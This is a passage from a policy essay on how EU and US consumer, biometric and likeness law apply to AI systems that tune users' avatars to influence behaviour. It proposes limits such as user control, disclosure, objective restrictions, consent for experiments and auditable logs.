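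The directive could also apply to a game that sells nothing during the extra half hour it keeps someone playing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that later interpretation has treated continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision the directive protects. The directive wouldn't help the employee in the pay talk, since she isn't a consumer. The AI Act protects people whether or not they are consumers, but only from significant harm.

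The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The ban doesn't apply to practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers, or to shops that sell only their own goods.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) acknowledges that the old law predates personalisation and in-app purchases, and that a review had found gaps and legal uncertainty. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported the day after publication that neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position. If both adopt the act, it would apply to companies 12 months after it enters into force.

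Several of its provisions would matter for avatars. Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would not require significant harm, unlike the AI Act's ban, and it would apply to the clothes shop, unlike the Digital Services Act. An avatar that the user controls and looks at throughout the session seems to be part of the interface, though a company might argue that it is content instead.

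The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act. It would include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement, which could cover a person who is grieving or has just left hospital. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's own impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities. But Article 12 of the proposal would ban only profiling-based advertisements that use sensitive data or target people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. The trader wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out whether someone was a minor. A system that learned to show slimmed pictures to adults when they felt worst about their bodies might therefore comply with Article 12, in which case an authority would have to rely on Article 10.

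Tuning an avatar to prolong play could also fall under proposed EU rules on addictive design. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed shortly before, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. For serious infringements across several countries, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

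### Unfairness and face scans in the United States

In the United States, the main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The claim "We personalise your avatar" could be deceptive if the company adjusts the avatar to make people spend more, because many users would want to know that before agreeing.

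A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. People can't avoid an influence they don't know about, so secret tuning would easily meet the second condition. On substantial injury, American law favours the shop's customers more than the AI Act does. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it could add up the losses of all 9,000 extra buyers. It would still have to show that they lost something, given that they all received jackets. The FTC also said that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so someone who came away disliking her body but had spent no money would be unlikely to get help from that part of the law.

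In a 2022 case against Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite, the FTC alleged that confusing buttons in the game's costume shop led players to buy things by accident, for example when they were only trying to preview an item. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The case shows that the FTC is willing to treat a game's design as unfair, but it was about charges that players never meant to incur. The concern with a tuned avatar is why a player wants to make the purchases she does intend.

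Some states also regulate the face scans that avatars may depend on. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company needs written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. They don't have to show that the scan harmed them. Texas and Washington have biometric laws too, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in users' photos.

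Illinois shoppers have already sued under the state's biometric privacy law over a product much like the clothes shop's pictures. Louis Vuitton's website let people see its glasses on their own faces, and in 2022 a federal court allowed shoppers to pursue part of a claim that the tool had scanned their faces without proper consent. Because the claim was about the scan, the Illinois law would not have stopped the company from choosing the most flattering picture, or using it to sell more glasses, if it had obtained written consent for the scan. The law also expressly excludes descriptions such as height and weight from its definition of biometric identifiers, though these are the features a system might be most likely to adjust.

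### Rights over one's own likeness

Many American states recognise a right to one's own likeness, which people can often rely on when a company uses their image without permission. These laws were written mainly to stop companies from using celebrities' faces to sell things. They suit the saleswoman whose old employer keeps using her digital double, and people whose Instagram photos strangers could turn into AI pictures with Meta's Muse Image. In both cases, someone other than the person depicted sees or uses the likeness.

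The only person who sees a tuned avatar may be the person it depicts. It is then hard for her to make the usual complaint, that a company has told the public she endorses its products. Defamation law has the same limit, because a false statement has to reach someone else before it can damage a reputation.

A lawsuit over Facebook's "Sponsored Stories" shows how close the law has come. Facebook showed users' names and profile pictures to their friends next to advertisements for brands the users had "liked". The users sued under California's likeness law, and Facebook settled for $20 million in 2013. The users argued that a friend's recommendation is worth money to an advertiser, and that Facebook had taken this value without asking. If Facebook had shown each advertisement only to the person pictured in it, there would have been no recommendation to a friend.

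A customer of the clothes shop could argue instead that using her face in an advertisement without her consent is unlawful even if only she sees it. California's statute forbids using someone's photograph or likeness to advertise or sell products without their consent, and it doesn't expressly require that anyone else see the advertisement. She could cite the self-endorsing experiments as evidence that her face has commercial value even when she is the only audience. The shop would probably answer that she suffered no loss of the kind the law was meant to prevent. It could also avoid the dispute by getting consent in its terms, as Snapchat did for personalised advertisements that only the user can see.

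Newer laws aimed at deepfakes mostly assume, as older laws do, that the viewer is someone other than the person depicted. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to use copyright law to protect everyone, not just performers, from realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The proposal targeted people who share such imitations with the public, so an image that appears only on the subject's own screen would fall outside its main purpose. Likeness laws might not help even when someone else sees the altered body. The manager in the pay talk sees a shorter version of the employee, but the employer hasn't used her image in advertising or shown it to the public.

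## What limits should apply?

Since 2016, researchers have proposed limits on virtual bodies that would close some gaps in existing law. Most were writing about headsets, smart glasses or robots in general, so applying their proposals to AI systems that tune avatars is an inference.

### Control over the avatar, and a way back

*Shaping the future* (Cork, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for letting users control their avatars. Its twelve authors, from universities and industry, settled on three principles for virtual and augmented reality at a 2024 workshop: trust, agency and inclusivity. Under agency, the paper cites the Proteus effect and argues that if an avatar's looks can change how its user behaves, the user should decide how it looks. It adds that people should get a worthwhile experience whatever they choose. Otherwise a company could punish users who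 turn tuning off with a worse game.

This rule would keep an avatar as its user left it until she switches tuning on, and would let her go back to the earlier version at any time. It would prevent the secret extra height in the game, and an avatar that gets slimmer by a millimetre a week. Its main drawback is that many people never touch their settings, so some who would have enjoyed exercising in a fitter body would never try one. An app could avoid most of this problem by asking each user once, at the start, whether she wants tuning.

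It is less obvious which version of her avatar she should go back to. A cartoon knight has no true height, and an AI-made likeness may already have lighter skin than its owner, as the audit of portrait editors suggests. The safest baseline is a version she has looked at and approved, and she should be able to keep a copy outside the company's servers. *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars* (Shineha, 2026) reviews worries about virtual bodies and remotely operated robots. In its discussion of exoskeletons, it warns against depending on a technology whose maker may go bankrupt or withdraw it.

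A regulator could check compliance by opening an account, pressing the reset button and measuring the avatar. But a company could make a player feel tall without changing her avatar, by shrinking everyone else's. Ma and colleagues changed the opponent's size in their online version of the height experiment and found no effect, but companies would still have a reason to try it if a rule covered only the user's own avatar.

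Control also involves who else may use an avatar. *Real Virtuality*, Madary and Metzinger's 2016 code of conduct, says that people who identify strongly with an avatar could suffer if someone stole it, and that a digital watermark might ensure that only the owner could use it. It also notes that a thief could alter a few details, so somebody would have to decide how similar is too similar, and that strict rules could restrict artists. It leaves the choice to regulators. Tuning avoids the hardest part of this problem, because an operator that alters the avatar in a user's account knows whose it is.

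### Saying what changed, and why

Many of the proposed labels, like the AI Act's, wouldn't show people what a change is for. Cork and colleagues suggest marking avatars to show whether a person or an AI controls them, whether their movements are live or recorded, and whether their expressions are natural or enhanced. Such markers could still be useful. Shineha describes a Japanese café whose staff work through remotely operated robots, where some people assumed that nobody was behind a robot and made offensive remarks in front of it. With a marker for enhanced expressions, the speed daters would also have known that software had altered their partners' smiles.

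Two papers in the Council of Europe's *Human Rights in Immersive Realities (XR)* (2026) address hidden changes more directly. The papers come from a conference in Strasbourg and give their authors' views, not the Council's. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to make digital alterations perceptible, for example with a subtle signal. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler proposes a right to "perceptual reliability", which would include the ability to understand when software is shaping what you perceive, and a right to "representational integrity", which would protect you from becoming something that other people's devices can edit.

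Shwartz Altshuler writes about smart glasses, but both rights also fit the conversation about pay. The employee and the manager could each complain that the software had distorted what they saw, and the employee could also complain that it had made her look smaller to the manager. Deciding which alterations are acceptable is difficult. A meeting app that brightens a badly lit face also alters how a person looks, but few people would object to it.

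Disclosure can also be disruptive. Cork and colleagues point out that constant requests for consent, like cookie notices on websites, would spoil an immersive experience. Madary and Metzinger suggest a small symbol that stays in view while researchers are recording someone's behaviour. A similar symbol could show that tuning is on, and users could tap it to see the change and its purpose. Long documents wouldn't work. Madary and Metzinger cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies we accept online would take each of us 244 hours a year.

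Cork and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,923 VR app policies that found significant gaps between companies' stated policies and their practices, so a regulator would have to test the software as well as read the notice. They also suggest measuring how well people understand what they have consented to, which a regulator could do. If most players think their new height is only decoration, the notice has failed even if it is accurate. A company could also make the label ineffective by putting it on every avatar, so that people stopped looking at it.

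Another approach is to make virtual worlds look less real. Mel Slater and colleagues examined the ethics of realism in a 2020 paper, which O'Hagan and colleagues cite on the risk of identity theft. Other researchers have since called for less realism to keep the virtual distinct from the real. Cork and colleagues prefer to tell people where content comes from, partly because training simulations often need to be realistic. They are probably right about tuned avatars. Less realism would make it harder to impersonate someone, but people in the marching experiment exercised more in front of doubles that they thought looked only slightly like them. Designers can also make a cartoon knight three centimetres taller as easily as a photorealistic one.

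### Limits on what the system may aim for

A limit on objectives would go further than disclosure. An operator could tune a person's avatar only towards an outcome that the person had picked. The fitness app could aim for more minutes of exercise but not for more coaching sales. The game could not aim for longer play. The shop could show customers an accurate picture but could not choose between avatar bodies based on sales.

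Madary and Metzinger propose something close to this for one kind of manipulation. They warn that software could give people a false sense of agency, so that they feel they made a movement their avatar made without them. They don't rule this out when it is subtle and beneficial, but they consider it unacceptable when it isn't meant to help the user, for instance when the operator does it out of greed. This test is harder to apply to a company than checking whether the user chose the outcome, because a company that keeps subscribers by getting them fit has both motives.

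A ban on commercial objectives alone would not cover well-intentioned attempts to influence users. In the Council of Europe proceedings, Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 workshop on VR for children where participants were enthusiastic about encouraging positive behaviour and attitudes. They also worried about who decides what is positive, and about how to stop VR from becoming a tool for mass manipulation of children. A school that secretly tuned its pupils' avatars to make the pupils care more about nature would be deciding for itself what is positive.

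The limit would rule out some useful commercial tuning. For example, a shop might learn which pictures lead to the fewest returns, which would help customers who now order three sizes and send two back. The shop could still do this if customers could choose "help me find the right size" as the objective.

The best way to enforce the limit would be to keep purchase records from the software that designs avatars, so that it can't learn from them directly. The company could get around this by giving the software a substitute, such as time spent on the coaching page, or by having an employee read the sales figures and pick the avatar by hand. The rule would have to cover decisions by staff as well as by software. Cork and colleagues favour a gentler method, in which governments reward business models that benefit users and don't depend on holding their attention. This might sway an undecided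 company, but a tax credit is unlikely to persuade one that earns more from tuning than the credit is worth.

### No secret experiments on people's bodies

Madary and Metzinger think that nobody should run a VR experiment if they can foresee that it will cause serious or lasting harm. They recognise that researchers often can't learn which experiences are harmful without exposing someone to them, so they would allow careful experiments that aim to find out what VR does to people. *A Self-Guiding Tool to Conduct Research With Embodiment Technologies Responsibly* argues that extending a person's sense of self to an avatar requires special ethical and legal consideration.

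Under a simple rule for both universities and companies, nobody could test versions of a person's body or face unless that person had agreed to be in a test. The games company could not then have discovered the value of extra height by trying it on players who didn't know they were being tested.

Large companies would lose less knowledge under this rule than they might claim. If 2% of a million users volunteered, the company could put 10,000 people in each of two groups, which is more than the 6,300 per group it needs to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. A start-up with 10,000 users would have only 100 in each group, and could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Volunteers may also respond differently from everyone else, so even the large company would know less about the users who declined.

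A company might evade the rule by calling its test a launch. For example, it could make avatars taller in Spain in March and in Portugal in June, and compare users in the two countries during the months between. The rule should therefore define a test by what the company measures. The rule would also need an exception for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and companies would probably use that exception to cover other tests.

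Registering tests in advance would make them harder to disguise. Cork and colleagues recommend registration and data sharing for long-term research on VR, to guard against selective reporting. If companies had to do the same, their disappointing results would also become public. The published research on the Proteus effect seems to lack such results.

### Children, patients and employees

In the Council of Europe proceedings, LeClair and colleagues tested how well one headset from 2023 protects children, using 68 questions based on ethical principles that young people had helped to write. The headset did well in offering creative software without exploitative rewards and in letting parents limit its use. But the company's protection for the youngest users seemed to rest on a statement that it didn't "knowingly" process data about children under 14, which nothing on the device checked. Parents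 also had to install a separate phone app to use the controls. The test covered only this headset, so others may be better or worse.

A ban on tuning children's avatars would have the same weakness if it covered only users the company knows to be children. Strict age checks would make the ban more effective, but everyone would have to hand over more personal data. Another option is to turn off commercial tuning for every player in games popular with children. Adults would lose little, since they could still design their own avatars.

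Burcin Genis-Ergün argues in the same volume that platforms should have an enhanced duty of care towards children, because harm in immersive settings often comes from the experience rather than from illegal or offensive content. This argument fits avatars well, since a moderator would find nothing to remove in an avatar with a slightly slimmer body. But a general duty of care leaves companies to guess what it requires, and Pan and colleagues note that there isn't even agreed guidance on the ages at which children should use VR. A duty of care that included a few specific bans would be easier to enforce.

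Protecting children from tuning shouldn't stop them from choosing an avatar. Cork and colleagues cite a study in which children, parents and experts all thought safety tools in social VR should preserve children's agency. Under a ban on tuning, a transgender teenager could still exercise that agency by making an avatar of the gender they identify with.

Madary and Metzinger recommend that researchers investigate clinical uses of VR only with certified medical staff present. This would prevent researchers from testing an app on people with eating disorders without anyone qualified to notice if they got worse. It would also slow research and exclude some patients who can only take part from home. A company could try to avoid the requirement by calling its treatment a wellness programme, so the rule should depend on whom the product targets and what it does to them.

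Employers have legitimate reasons to set some rules. Cork and colleagues accept that a workplace might require realistic avatars, and Shineha mentions 2024 Japanese guidelines on using avatar robots at work, which cover workers' legal status and cross-border work. An employer could publish an avatar dress code that applies to everyone, but adjusting the height of one employee's avatar before discussing her pay would be quite different. Banning employers from tuning avatars in interviews, appraisals and pay talks would have almost no downside, because an employee who wanted to practise negotiating in a taller body could still do so. The ban would have to cover suppliers too, or an employer could buy meeting software that made the same changes automatically.

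### Records that an outsider can check

The employee in the pay talk can't complain about a change she doesn't know about. Outside experts may not be able to help her either. LeClair and colleagues struggled to find out whether anyone had independently audited their headset for children's rights, and they treat the missing information as a finding in itself.

A useful log would record each change to an avatar, who could see it, what data the system used and the system's objective. For the pay talk, an accurate entry might read "height reduced by 3 cm, visible to employee and manager, objective: lower salary". Few employers would record that objective, so an auditor would also have to check the log against what the software did.

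The number of checks needn't be large. Suppose a company leaves 5% of its changes out of the log. If an auditor observes 59 changes at random, for example by using test accounts, the chance that all of them are in the log is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. The test accounts would have to look like ordinary users, because a company that recognised them could behave well only while the auditor was watching.

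A log shows what a company changed but not whether it made any difference. To find out, a regulator could require the company to leave a random 1% of users with unaltered avatars. In the earlier example of a virtual shop with a million users, tuning raised the share who bought something from 10% to 10.9%. With 10,000 people in the unaltered group, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003

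or 0.3 percentage points. The true difference is three times that, so the comparison would detect it about 85% of the time. The company would lose very little, and the regulator would learn something that dozens of small laboratory experiments can't tell it.

The main drawback of logs is the privacy risk. A list of every change to a woman's virtual body, next to a record of how she responded, could embarrass her if it leaked. Removing her name might not be enough, since her movements could still identify her. Cork and colleagues recommend processing data on the user's own device, and cite Apple's Vision Pro headset, which doesn't transmit eye-tracking data. An avatar's full history could likewise stay on the headset, while the auditor received only the settings and totals.

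Someone would also need the power to act on what the auditor found. Cork and colleagues propose an independent regulator that would include both experts and non-experts and set stricter rules for riskier products. They compare it to the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices in the United States. The industry's own XR Association has no regulatory authority.

### The limits applied to the four cases

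The table assumes that operators obey each limit.

| Limit | Fitter self, on request | Taller avatars in a game | Customers pictured in a shop's jackets | Employee made shorter in a pay talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User control | She can keep one build | Players stay the same height unless they opt in | The shop has to ask first | Prevented, if control covers what the manager sees |
| Disclosure | She learns why her build changes | Players know, but may still play longer | Customers learn how the shop picks pictures | Both people know, but it is still unfair |
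| Limit on objectives | Exercise allowed, coaching sales banned | Banned | Accurate pictures allowed, picking them by sales banned | Banned |
| No secret experiments | Tests need her agreement | The company can't test heights secretly | The shop can't test bodies secretly | Little effect if the employer isn't testing anything |
| Special protection | Applies if she is a patient or a child | Applies to children | Applies to children | Banned |
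| Logs | Show whether exercise or sales drove the changes | Reveal the reason for the height | Reveal any slimming | Give her evidence for a complaint |

Disclosure is the easiest of these limits to write into law, but on its own it would let all four operators continue their current practices. The limit on objectives would change their behaviour the most, but it is also the easiest to evade, so it would achieve little without logs.

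### Should limits wait for proof of harm?

Some people would argue that the effects are too modest and uncertain to justify most of these limits. No published experiment has shown that an AI system can strengthen the effects by tuning avatars. Consumer law already bans misleading pictures of jackets. Special rules would add costs for small companies and might discourage helpful uses, such as treatment for distorted body image. Employers can also put job applicants at a disadvantage without avatars, for example by seating them in low chairs, and no one has proposed a law against doing so.

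This side's most important premise comes from Madary and Metzinger, who argue that regulation in an open society must rest on rational argument and the available evidence. But they don't conclude that general law is enough, since they want regulators to pay attention to false agency and to who owns an avatar.

The proposals also rest on less evidence than their number suggests. O'Hagan and colleagues complain that existing recommendations for immersive technology often reflect a consensus among a few selected contributors, and that the evidence behind them is often unclear. The proposals here also aren't fully independent. Slater commented on Madary and Metzinger's code and helped organise the Strasbourg conference, and Pan co-wrote both the 2025 principles and one of the conference papers.

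Others think governments should act before anyone has demonstrated harm. Cork and colleagues argue that earlier technologies spread faster than the law could respond, so some people were hurt before they had legal protection, and others felt they were losing freedoms when the rules took effect. O'Hagan and colleagues have doubts about the existing recommendations, but they also fear that meaningful regulation will be slow and difficult once everyone is wearing the devices.

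Influence through a person's own body might need earlier action than other kinds because people are unlikely to report it, and consumer law depends partly on complaints. An applicant can see that her chair is low and ask for another, but an employee who feels unusually timid in a virtual meeting will probably blame herself. Madary and Metzinger consider VR's influence on the sense of self perhaps the deepest theoretical reason for caution. This is the least certain part of the argument, because nobody has shown that a tuned avatar influences people more than an equally well-tuned advertisement. The self may therefore matter less in practice than in theory.

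To make its case, the side that favours general law would need more than another small study with no significant result. It would need trials of tuned avatars, lasting months, that could rule out any effect large enough to matter. To show that an effect is smaller than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, with an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero, a trial needs

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,900

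people in each group. It would also have to look for rare harms, which averages conceal. If none of 84 people in an experiment suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/84, or 3.6%, which would be 36,000 people on a platform with a million users. Finally, it would need evidence that ordinary consumer law works here, for example that regulators can detect secret tuning when a cooperating company plants some for them to find.

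Those who favour precaution would need to show that the effects last or accumulate, or that people can't resist them even when they know about them. A trial that compared tuned avatars with tuned web pages could test whether influence through the self differs from other kinds of influence. They would also need to measure what people who benefit from tuning would lose under the limits. Finally, they would need to say in advance which results would persuade them to lift a restriction, because otherwise no reassuring evidence could count against their rules.

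The case for some of these limits hardly depends on the dispute over how much avatars affect people. An off switch, an honest notice and a group of users with unaltered avatars are easy to provide. They would be worth having even if avatars turned out to have no effect, because they would let us find that out. The ban on tuning avatars in pay talks is also justified whatever the size of the effect, because the practice is unfair even when it fails.

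A general limit on objectives is harder to justify now, because it would stop adults from accepting some offers they might want. A government could apply it only to children at first, and extend it to adults if comparisons with the unaltered group showed that tuning was changing what people bought or how long they played. The children's rule could also lapse after five years unless the evidence supported renewing it. One obstacle to collecting that evidence, Pan and colleagues point out, is that children who answer questionnaires by pointing at happy or sad faces may choose the happy ones because they like them.
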